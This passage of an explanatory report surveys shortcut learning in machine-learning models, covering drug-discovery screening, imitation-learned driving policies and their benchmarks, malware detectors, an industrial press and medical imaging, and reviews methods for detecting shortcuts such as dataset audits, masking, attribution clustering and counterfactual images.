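Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) replied to the criticism in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argue that the usual error measures favour predicting the average, because most genes hardly respond to any given change, and that deep-learning models do better on measures that distinguish informative predictions from uninformative ones. The objection is reasonable, but an uninformative baseline is easier to beat than the additive rule, which uses real measurements of both genes. Whether a model beats the additive rule matters to a laboratory that already has those measurements.

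### What laboratory tests catch and what they miss

A shortcut does the least harm when researchers use a model only to choose candidates and then test each one. This safeguard is routine in drug discovery because false positives are common even without shortcuts. Kim and colleagues analysed three earlier searches in which researchers used docking to screen between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules, then tested several hundred or more in the laboratory. Of the 2,340 compounds tested, 1,687 were inactive by the studies' thresholds, although the researchers had deliberately included some with mediocre or poor docking scores.

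Kim's team asked whether co-folding models could have separated the active compounds from the inactive ones beforehand. The table gives the AUC for each of three measures: the docking score, AlphaFold 3's confidence in the ligand's position, and the binding strength predicted by Boltz-2.

| Target protein | Active / tested | Docking | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 201 / 506 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
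| AmpC β-lactamase | 247 / 1,293 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 / 541 | about 0.71 | 0.46 | about 0.71 |

The comparison favours docking somewhat, because docking had selected the compounds. AlphaFold 3's developers also didn't design its confidence score to predict activity. But a laboratory that used the score to choose compounds for the dopamine receptor would have done slightly worse than one that chose at random, and every wrong choice would have meant synthesising and testing a useless compound.

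A team can see when a model wastes experiments, but laboratory tests can't reveal the good candidates that the model ranked too low for anyone to test. Suppose a collection of 10,000 compounds contains 200 active ones, of which 150 resemble known drugs and 50 are of a new kind. A laboratory can test 500. A model that scores compounds by their resemblance to known drugs might select 500 familiar ones, including 100 that are active. The success rate would be 20%, ten times better than chance, and the team would be pleased with the model. But the model would have missed all 50 active compounds of the new kind, and nothing in the results would indicate that they exist.

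If the team then adds its results to the training data, the next model will have more data only on familiar compounds. Research is already concentrated on these. In the collection by Škrinjar and colleagues, 75% of the ligands scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to a complex in the training data, and the two largest clusters were 171 complexes of a single coronavirus protein and 136 of protein kinases, a family of common drug targets. A laboratory can check for the bias by testing some compounds that the model ranks low, as the researchers in the three docking searches did. This leaves fewer experiments for the most promising candidates.

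Testing a candidate also confirms only what the test measures. A test showing that a compound binds doesn't confirm the ligand's predicted position, which chemists often use to decide how to improve the compound. Hasyim warns that misplaced ligands can spoil the calculations used at this stage. Unless a team first determines the structure by experiment, it could start with a compound that works and spend months modifying the wrong part of it.

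## Driving, security and industry, and how exposure compares across sectors

When a shortcut leads a classifier to a wrong label, a person may still notice the error. A driving system's output directly controls steering and braking, and each action changes what its sensors record next. This feedback allows a kind of shortcut that a system for reading X-rays can't have.

### Learning to drive by copying people

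In imitation learning for driving, developers record what human drivers see and do, then train a network to predict the drivers' actions from what they saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can fail, using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the video includes the dashboard, the network can learn to predict braking from the light instead of from the pedestrian ahead. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. The network drives better if it is trained with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

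A car's past motion can reveal the driver's next decision in the same way. Suppose a recording contains ten decisions per second, each to brake or not, and the driver switches once every ten seconds. A rule that repeats the previous decision is right 99% of the time. If the rule controlled the car, it would never start braking, because it would be repeating its own previous decision instead of the driver's.

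The X-ray models failed when the hospital or scanner changed, but this rule would fail even in the same car on the same street, because the distribution of inputs shifts as soon as the policy takes over from the human driver. Testing on held-out recordings of human driving can't reveal the fault, however many drives are included.

De Haan's team demonstrated the effect in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. A network given this number predicted held-out human-style play better than one without it, but scored lower when it played the game. The team also cites an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's past path predicted held-out drives better than one without it, but had more collisions (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55) and needed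 more interventions (2.94 ± 1.79 against 1.30 ± 0.78). These ranges overlap, so the comparison is weak on its own, but two other driving studies had also found that adding past motion made imitation worse.

Later work named particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concerns the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action. In the related inertia problem, a policy learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier study attributed such failures to distribution shift caused by feedback rather than to confusion about causes. On that account, small errors carry the car into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes larger errors. The two explanations are compatible, since a policy that relies on its own past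 actions is especially sensitive to such a shift, but they suggest different remedies. One is to hide the misleading input, and the other is to collect human corrections in the unfamiliar situations. The 2026 paper calls the whole family "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

### High scores without looking at the road

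For years, researchers compared driving policies mainly on recorded drives. In this open-loop testing, a policy plans a path for the next few seconds, and the evaluator measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The car never follows the plan, so a mistake has no consequences.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined this practice on nuScenes, a widely used collection of real drives. They trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's velocity, acceleration and turning rate, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with VAD and UniAD, two much larger planners that also use cameras. The table gives averages over the first three seconds of each plan.

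| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Plans that hit another road user or obstacle | Plans that cross the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
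| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

On the two usual measures, Ego-MLP, which had no visual input, did about as well as the planners that had it. One reason is that 73.9% of the data show a car driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually correct. On a third measure, which Li's team added, the planners with both kinds of input did better than Ego-MLP.

Ego-MLP's score reveals a weakness in the benchmark but doesn't show how the larger planners work, so the researchers also changed VAD's inputs. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its average distance from the human's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Its collision rate rose proportionally more, from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras had contributed something. When the researchers halved the speed that VAD received, the distance rose to 3.19 metres.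 Li's team consider this sensitivity a safety risk, but it is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the blank-image result, because any good planner would plan badly with a false speed.

### Tests in which the car's actions count

In closed-loop testing, the simulated car carries out the policy's plan, and the policy then receives new images from the car's new position. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, describe policies whose good results in open-loop tests do not carry over to closed-loop driving. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) mentions the same contrast for models that receive the car's past motion, and gives shortcuts as the likely cause.

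Some newer benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, one of the most popular, filters out the easiest scenes and scores each plan on collisions, progress and staying on the road. But in its first version, the policy makes a single four-second plan, and the other vehicles don't react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes it as open-loop testing with better measures. It classes Bench2Drive, which runs 220 routes in a simulator, as fully closed-loop.

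Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how much performance on these benchmarks depends on seeing the traffic. They removed the cameras from a planner called DrivoR and gave it stored information from up to ten earlier drives past the same place. This could include the road layout and whether the place was usually crowded, but not where any car or pedestrian was during the current drive.

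| Version of DrivoR | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| With cameras | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| With memories of earlier drives, no cameras | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| With neither | 72.9 | 2.4% |

The version without cameras came close to human drivers, who scored 94.8 on NAVSIM. It even stopped at red lights it couldn't see. In most of these cases, the recording began when the human was already braking, so the initial speed and acceleration indicated that the car was stopping, and the stored crosswalk gave the planner a place to stop. Every Bench2Drive route starts with the car standing still, which removes this clue. AD-MLP, an earlier planner that used only the car's own motion and did well on nuScenes, completed none of them.

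The researchers checked whether the planner with cameras had memorised the test locations. They retrained it without data from Pittsburgh and tested it there on NAVSIM's second version. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorised streets don't explain its performance.

Closed-loop testing helps only if the routes require the car to react to other road users. On a benchmark with mostly straight routes, the version with memories scored 32.2 and the version with cameras scored 36.4. In another simulator, with extra road users added to create dangerous situations, the version with memories scored 28.1 and the version with cameras scored 53.8. Even on Bench2Drive, the planner with memories completed all five routes in which a vehicle merges from a slip road, because it had learned to always slow down there.

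Closed-loop tests can contain shortcuts of their own. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites evidence that policies learn to steer towards the navigation points that mark the route. A high score can also come from a fault in the scoring, even when the policy hasn't learned to exploit anything. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes such a policy, which had no vision but ranked highest on NAVSIM because the scoring does not penalise a failure if the reference drive fails too.

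Löwens's experiment shows how well a planner can score without seeing the traffic, but not whether planners with cameras use them to avoid people. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested this on six released policies in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). They took 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, digitally erased the pedestrian, and compared each policy's plans for the two versions. They ran every scene at the recorded speed and at two other speeds. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person would have been. They counted a policy as avoiding the pedestrian if showing it the person shifted its plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of distance from the person. This happened in only 15 of the 787 cases, or 1.9%.

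On another set of scenes, darkening the image changed the plans two to four times as much as removing the pedestrian did. Three of the policies sped up, one by 37%, although a careful driver might slow down in the dark. Collisions depended mainly on how far ahead a policy planned to drive. One policy had few collisions because it planned to cover only half the distance a human would, and it would lose that protection if further training made it drive faster.

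These results are alarming but don't give a crash rate. The tests were open-loop, and a policy that replans several times a second might still brake later. In many of the recordings the car was standing still, so the higher speeds didn't match the images. One policy had trained only in a simulator. The experiment also shows more clearly which feature the policies neglected than which features they used instead.

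These policies all come from research or public releases, so they are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, whose safety depends on the whole vehicle and its operating conditions. Waymo's published crash record, for example, reflects both. But the underlying concern also applies to newer systems. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still lists causal confusion among the main problems of driving policies trained by imitation.

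### Security software and the origin of its examples

Developers of security software often collect harmful and harmless examples from different places, much as the developers of COVID-19 detectors did. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on two detectors of malicious Android apps. In one dataset, the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese app markets. In the other, both kinds came from Google's store. On the second dataset, the share of malicious apps found was more than 10% lower for one detector and more than 15% lower for the other. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because most apps were harmless. For one detector, the web address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs that an app was safe.

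The same researchers examined a recorded attack on a network of internet-connected devices. A simple threshold on how often data packets arrived detected the attack better than a detector built from many neural networks. The recording was therefore too easy to test whether a detector could find a quieter attack, though this result doesn't show which clue the networks used.

In security, unlike in medicine, an opponent may look for the shortcut. If a detector treats the address of Google's store as a sign that an app is safe, an attacker can insert that address into a malicious app. An attacker with access to the training data can also create a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts this practice, called data poisoning, among the sources of spurious correlations. The attacker might add a harmless-looking mark to many safe examples and later put the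 same mark on malware.

### A metal press that ran at different speeds

The best-documented industrial case concerns a high-speed press that makes metal parts. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise defective production runs from a sensor curve. The press ran at different speeds, such as 80 or 225 strokes per minute. Speed didn't affect part quality, but it changed the friction and forces in the press, and so the shape of the curve. In the training data, no speed had both normal and defective runs, so the network could use speed to tell them apart.

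The model received only the sensor curve and relied on parts of it that vary with speed. Because speed wasn't a separate input, an engineer couldn't have prevented this by deleting a column labelled "speed". Descriptions of this case sometimes say, less exactly, that the model used speed instead of force.

The network's accuracy was 66% on test data without the confounder, compared with 95% for a network trained on runs at the same speed. Guessing would give 50%, because the measure counts normal and defective runs equally. The 66% figure had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across five training runs. An expert marked two stretches of the curve that depended on speed, and the researchers trained the network to ignore them. Accuracy rose to 78%, but the network then relied on other stretches affected by speed. Marking four stretches raised accuracy to 82%.

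Kraus's team also planted artificial shortcuts in other sensor data. On a fault-detection dataset, one network's test accuracy fell from 99% to 74% and another's from 98% to 53%. These experiments show that such networks readily use a shortcut when one exists, but they don't measure how often factories' own data contain one.

The press network only evaluated finished runs. A system that controls a machine could also copy its own past actions, as a driving policy does, and there is some evidence of related faults in robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites robot policies that tie their movements to the camera's position and ignore their instructions. Such a robot might stop working properly after a technician moves the camera.

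### What is known about aviation

There appears to be no public case of a shortcut causing an aircraft accident. Airliner flight software mostly follows rules that engineers wrote, which leaves little room for learned shortcuts. The concern is newer systems, such as cameras that recognise a runway during landing. A network trained on images of a few airports could learn to recognise the surrounding buildings or roads instead of the runway, and one trained on computer-generated images could rely on how the rendering software draws runways. A system trained on recordings of pilots could learn to repeat its own last control movement.

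These are inferences from other fields. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because learned systems have rarely controlled aircraft.

### Comparing the sectors

Five factors largely determine how exposed a sector is to harm from shortcuts. The table scores each sector on each factor, from 1 (low exposure) to 3 (high exposure). The scores are judgements based on many experiments for medical imaging, research and driving (meaning driverless cars), a few experiments for security and industry, and mostly reasoning for aviation.

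| Sector | Severity of an error | Link between data source and answer | Delay before errors show | Difficulty of testing new conditions | Lack of an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | 3: a missed disease can kill | 3: scanner, ward and treatment all follow the diagnosis | 3: looks like any other missed diagnosis | 2: other hospitals have images, but few record the confounders | 2: a doctor usually reads the scan too, but can't see what a score relied on |
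| Clinical language models | 2: from a faulty note to dangerous advice | 2: wording often suggests the answer | 3: a wrong answer can sound plausible | 2: questions are easy to alter, but their variety is endless | 3: patients may ask without a doctor |
| Drug and biology research | 1: mostly wasted work | 3: near-copies and shared laboratories | 2: bad candidates fail soon, missed ones never show | 2: new measurements are possible but costly | 1: experiments come before patients |
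| Driving | 3: a crash can kill | 3: past motion nearly gives away the next action | 1: a crash is obvious at once | 2: simulators help, but rare events are hard to reproduce | 3: nobody in the car can step in |
| Aviation | 3: a crash can kill hundreds | 2: data may come from few airports | 1: a failed landing is obvious | 2: simulators and test flights help, but rare conditions remain | 1: pilots and separate instruments |
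| Security | 2: costly, seldom directly fatal | 3: harmful and harmless examples come from different places | 3: an intruder can stay hidden for months | 3: attackers invent new conditions | 2: other defences exist, but nobody reviews an alarm that never sounded |
| Industrial control | 2: usually scrap, sometimes injury | 2: machine settings can follow the defect | 2: inspection may find bad parts late | 1: a factory can run the machine at each setting | 1: inspection and separate safety switches |

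The scores for clinical language models cover very different uses. Zhu and colleagues cite chatbots that gave potentially harmful cancer advice, but also describe software that drafts a doctor's notes under supervision. The note-drafting software would score 1 or 2 on lack of a check.

Adding the scores weights each factor equally, which is also a judgement. The next table shows how the totals change when one factor counts double.

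| Sector | Equal weights | Severity doubled | Delay doubled | Lack of a check doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging | 13 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Security | 13 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Clinical language models | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Driving | 12 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Drug and biology research | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Aviation | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Industrial control | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Medical imaging and security have the highest exposure scores, but the order of the top four sectors means little because changing a single score by one point could put any of them first or tied for first. Driving overtakes medical imaging if the lack of a check is weighted more than twice as heavily as delay, and security overtakes medical imaging if the difficulty of testing is weighted more heavily than severity.

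The gap between the top four and the other three is more reliable. Medical imaging scores at least as high as research, aviation and industrial control on every factor, so no choice of weights can rank any of those three above it. Aviation would rank above clinical language models only if severity counted more than four times as much as each of the other factors.

Adding scores also understates the value of a good check. If staff or a separate instrument catches nearly every error before it does harm, a severe error matters much less, whatever the other scores are. Exposure can therefore differ more between two uses in the same sector than between two sectors. A driver who is watching the road can correct a lane-keeping system, but the same software in an empty taxi has no driver to correct it. This protection depends on the driver's attention, which tends to decline when a system seldom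 fails.

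## Finding shortcuts before deployment

A watchful driver or a second instrument can catch some of the errors a shortcut causes during use, but developers can also search for the shortcut itself before release. They can start with the data, before training a model.

### Auditing the data

A confounder can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the answer and the model can detect it in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool that measures both properties. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed the tool, which reached the general press in August 2026 when The Jerusalem Post published *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

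G-AUDIT needs the data, the right answers and a list of recorded attributes for each case, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. It first calculates each attribute's utility:

utility = H(answer) − H(answer | attribute)

H is again the average uncertainty. In the invented hospital with two scanners, half of the patients are ill, so the answer has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing the scanner reduces this to 0.14 bits, so the scanner's utility is 0.86. The tool also corrects for chance, because an attribute with many possible values always seems to predict the answer a little.

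Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. G-AUDIT divides the data into parts, trains a network on all but one, uses it to predict the attribute in the remaining part, and repeats this until every case has a prediction. If the disease changes the image, a network might guess the scanner by recognising the disease, so G-AUDIT trains separate networks on ill and healthy patients.

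Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
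| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size stand out as possible shortcuts, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. The networks could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but didn't help to predict malignancy, so it is an unlikely shortcut in this collection.

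If there are two equally common answers and the attribute has two values, a utility of 0.05 means that the attribute matches the answer in about 63% of cases. The photoacoustic networks were already biased when the device and the diagnosis were linked about that strongly. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how often it matched the diagnosis, and trained a model at each level. They then reversed the mark's meaning in the test images. When the mark had the same utility as the year or image size, this lowered the AUC by about 0.2. That is roughly a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and seldom reverse completely.

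The tool also works on text and tables. In medical notes labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a temperature that nobody had taken.

G-AUDIT can't assess an attribute that nobody recorded. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler, because doctors there track tumour growth. A model could learn to associate rulers with cancer and then fail on smartphone pictures. The records for the skin-lesion collection didn't include rulers, so the audit couldn't have scored them. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their tool would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but it could have done so only after somebody had done the harder work of noting which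 patients had a drain.

A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a confounder, because a real sign of disease also predicts the answer and is visible in the image. An expert therefore has to judge which attributes are legitimate. Even then, the audit yields only a hypothesis about what a model might learn. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes how to test such a hypothesis for models that predict whether two proteins interact. Researchers change the suspected feature in the training data or the model, retrain, and compare the results with the originals.

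### Hiding the relevant region

Developers can test a trained model by hiding the part of the image that matters for the task and checking whether the model is still accurate. This is a milder version of testing a vision-language model without any image. Developers need to know where the relevant evidence is, but not what the shortcut might be.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained some networks on complete images and others on images with either the lungs or everything except the lungs hidden. Some masks followed the outline of the lungs, while others covered a whole rectangle around them so that the networks couldn't use the lungs' shape.

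With the rectangle hidden, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the rest of the image contained useful information beyond these facts. Most of this information was specific to the collection. On American X-rays, the networks trained without the rectangle had an AUC of 0.58 for fluid, compared with 0.72 for those trained on complete images.

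Some legitimate evidence can remain when the lungs are hidden, such as the outline of an enlarged heart, so the researchers asked a radiology resident to examine a sample of the masked images. The resident found two of the 35 conditions present in them, one of which was an enlarged heart. The resident also had trouble with complete images without other information, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between human and machine.

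These results show that the surroundings contain clues, but not that a network trained on complete images uses them. Sourget and colleagues tested this by giving masked images to the networks trained on complete ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. This suggests a shortcut, but the networks may also have done worse with only the lungs visible because lungs on a black background look less like the training images than an X-ray with the lungs removed does.

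The glaucoma results looked much more reassuring. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors diagnose it from photographs of the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye. The networks had an AUC of 0.68 on complete images, 0.78 on the disc alone, and 0.44 when a rectangle covered the disc. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that the networks used the right evidence.

Sourget and colleagues also tested whether the size of the disc affected the networks' diagnoses. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre, but disc size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks may have been reacting partly to the rim of surrounding tissue, which they had never seen in training. But the networks trained with the disc hidden also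 improved when the hidden patch was larger in the glaucoma images, which adds no tissue, so size probably did influence the diagnosis. Since disc size varies between populations, a model that relies on it could do worse on groups that are rare in its training data.

### Attribution maps and their clustering

An attribution map couldn't have settled the glaucoma question, because it shows which part of the image influenced the output but not which property of that part. A good model should find its evidence in the optic disc, so the map could highlight the disc whether the model compares the cup with the disc or only measures the disc.

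Layer-wise relevance propagation produces these maps by starting with the model's score for an answer and distributing it backwards through the network until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score, so if a picture scores 10 for "horse", the source tag might receive 7 and everything else 3. SHAP instead covers patches of the image in many combinations and estimates how much each patch contributes to the output. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to show that their X-ray model used both the heart itself and pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart.

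Looking through thousands of maps by hand is slow, and a few examples can't show that a model never uses a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis to automate part of the work:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class.
2. Reduce the maps to a lower resolution.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and group similar ones together by spectral clustering.
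4. Have a person inspect typical images and maps from each group and decide whether the model's strategy makes sense.

The horse photographs fell into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. The analysis also found a shortcut in a second model, a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky at the edge of the photograph. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

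The clustering step produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two neighbouring ones suggests how many clusters there are. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which adapted the method to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. If the analyst chooses too few, a rare strategy can disappear into a larger cluster. Delzer and Bender also found that the method labelled rare groups poorly. Researchers can also compare average maps, as *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) did for groups of brain scans.

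Clustering can't reveal a shortcut that the individual maps don't show. A scanner's noise pattern, for example, covers the whole image, so no particular spot stands out. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so a map that highlights the lung might reflect the scanner's noise there. Sourget and colleagues also found maps that highlighted the edges of X-rays for no apparent reason, so they had no explanation to test.

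### Shortcut testing

The scanner-noise problem suggests measuring how strongly a model encodes a confounder instead of where in the input the confounder appears. But a model can encode an attribute without using it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore varied how strongly a model encoded a patient's age and checked whether its errors changed.

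They trained a network mainly to detect fluid around the lungs, but gave it a second output that predicted the patient's age. They then varied the age task's influence on the shared part of the network. A positive setting made the network learn more about age, and a negative one made it discard information about age. They trained 125 models, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings.

To measure how much each model encoded about age, they froze its shared part and trained a simple predictor of age on top of it. A large error in predicted age meant that the model encoded little about age. They also measured how strongly each model's rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with age. If these rates vary less in models that encode less about age, the errors depend on the encoding, which indicates a shortcut. In the table, this appears as a negative correlation between the error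 in predicted age and how strongly the rates vary with age.

| Task and training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| The same, with a larger age gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| The same, with ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

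The first three rows are good evidence that the test works, since the correlation strengthened when the researchers created a stronger link with age and disappeared when they removed the link. They also show why encoding alone is a poor warning sign. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, but by 47% after training on the data with the larger gap.

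Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut probably doesn't explain why their acne model was less sensitive in older patients. The evidence for this is thin, because the acne correlation is nearly as strong as the one in the first row, and the two results differ mainly in which side of the usual 0.05 significance threshold they fall on. It would be fairer to say that the test didn't detect an age shortcut for acne but couldn't rule one out.

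The method has also detected a race-based shortcut in a model that recognised enlarged hearts. Some of the alternative models in that case were fairer than the original and just as accurate. But the test requires a record of the attribute and enough patients in each group, and training 125 models takes a lot of computation. It also examines a training procedure rather than a particular finished model, and D'Amour and colleagues showed with the copies they trained that models from the same procedure can behave differently.

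### Counterfactual images

A developer who has only the finished model can test for a shortcut by changing only the suspected confounder in an image. If the answer changes, the model relied on that feature, at least for that image. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures and compared two models that both had excellent test scores. The first classifier became much less confident, while the output of the neural network trained on the same collection hardly changed.

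Removing a chest drain from an image without leaving a visible hole is harder than cutting out a tag, but image generators can now fill the hole. Sourget and colleagues mention a system by Weng and colleagues that restricts the changes to a marked area, and another by Pérez-García and colleagues in which the user marks one area to edit and another to preserve. Preserving part of the image matters because a generator learns from the same kinds of data as the classifier. If most of the drains in its training images were in collapsed lungs, it may also make the lung look healthier when it erases the drain. Testers would then mistake an effect of the disease for an effect of the drain.

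Even a perfect edit tests only the shortcut it targets. Erasing drains from an image, for example, doesn't show whether the model relies on scanner noise. An unchanged answer can also be misleading if the image contains several clues to the same confounder, because the model can still use the clues that remain. The pneumonia X-rays, for instance, contained several clues to the hospital they came from.

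### Finding the groups that fail

Some methods start from the model's errors and don't require anyone to name a confounder in advance. GEORGE (2020) and Domino (2022) take a labelled set of cases, with a numerical description of each, and look for clusters of similar cases with unusually many errors. GEORGE takes the descriptions from the audited model, while Domino takes them from a separate model that relates images to text. In the collapsed-lung study, such a method might have found a cluster of patients without drains, and a radiologist could then have recognised what those patients had in common.

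Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* that a failing group doesn't reveal which feature caused the failures. The cases may just be difficult, as with the subtle hip fractures. The test set also needs enough cases in which the confounder and the answer disagree, because otherwise the shortcut causes no errors to cluster.

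Achara and colleagues combine the search for failing groups with attribution maps, so that an auditor can find several shortcuts in the same model. They compare the audited model with a balanced model, trained for the same task on data where the suspected confounder is equally common with each answer, and with a confounder model, which predicts the confounder. In each image, they look for regions where the audited model's map resembles the confounder model's map more than the balanced model's map would explain. They then sort the images into eight recurring patterns.

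The researchers tested the method on five datasets in which they had deliberately created strong correlations. In the chest X-rays, for example, 90% of the training images with fluid around the lungs came from women and 90% of those without it came from men. The audited models' accuracy differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between their best and worst groups, compared with 10 to 12 points for the balanced models. The evidence linked to sex was mostly around the shadow of the breasts and below the lungs.

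To see whether the patterns would help an auditor, the team estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half. Across the datasets, the riskiest 20% contained substantially more than 20% of the errors. The model had misclassified nine of the ten celebrity photographs that best matched one pattern. Of the ten, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, which fits the known weakness of such models on blond men.

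The maps were less reliable for locating the shortcut itself. Hiding the regions with the strongest task evidence usually reduced accuracy more than hiding random regions, but hiding the supposed shortcut regions had little effect on accuracy and sometimes narrowed, sometimes widened the gap between groups. This may be partly because masking creates unnatural images. The method also needs a record of the suspected confounder to build the two comparison models, so it can show how a known confounder operates but can't discover an unknown one.

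### Combining many detectors

Every detection method has blind spots, so developers might run many of them and count how many agree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods in one software package and evaluates 13 of them. These methods examine embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts its inputs into. They also need the answers and a record of each attribute to be tested, but not access to the rest of the model.

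The researchers first tested 12 methods on artificial embeddings in which they knew whether two groups differed. Three methods raised an alarm every time, even when there was no difference. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five flagged a small planted difference, so the rule would have missed it.

They then tested embeddings of real chest X-rays for traces of the patient's sex, age and race. The last column leaves out the three methods that always raise an alarm.

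| X-ray collection | Attribute | Methods that detected it, of 13 | Without the three unreliable methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert | Age and race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Age and race | 5 | 2 |

No attribute in the full MIMIC-CXR sample reached seven votes, although a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex almost perfectly from one model's embeddings. A strict threshold can thus miss an attribute that the embeddings clearly encode. Using only simple classifiers can also miss attributes, since they detected sex but not race, which other methods flagged. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models encode race in a more complicated way.

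That explanation is plausible, but two votes out of ten are weak support for it. One of the methods that often flagged the X-ray data, a test of frequency patterns, also raised false alarms every time on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers. Some of the X-ray embeddings were larger, with 768. The votes also aren't independent, because several methods examine the same property in similar ways. Finding an attribute in a model also doesn't show that the model's answers depend on that attribute, as Brown and colleagues showed for age. Cajas and colleagues therefore treat a detection as a reason to investigate further.

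### Describing a shortcut nobody has named

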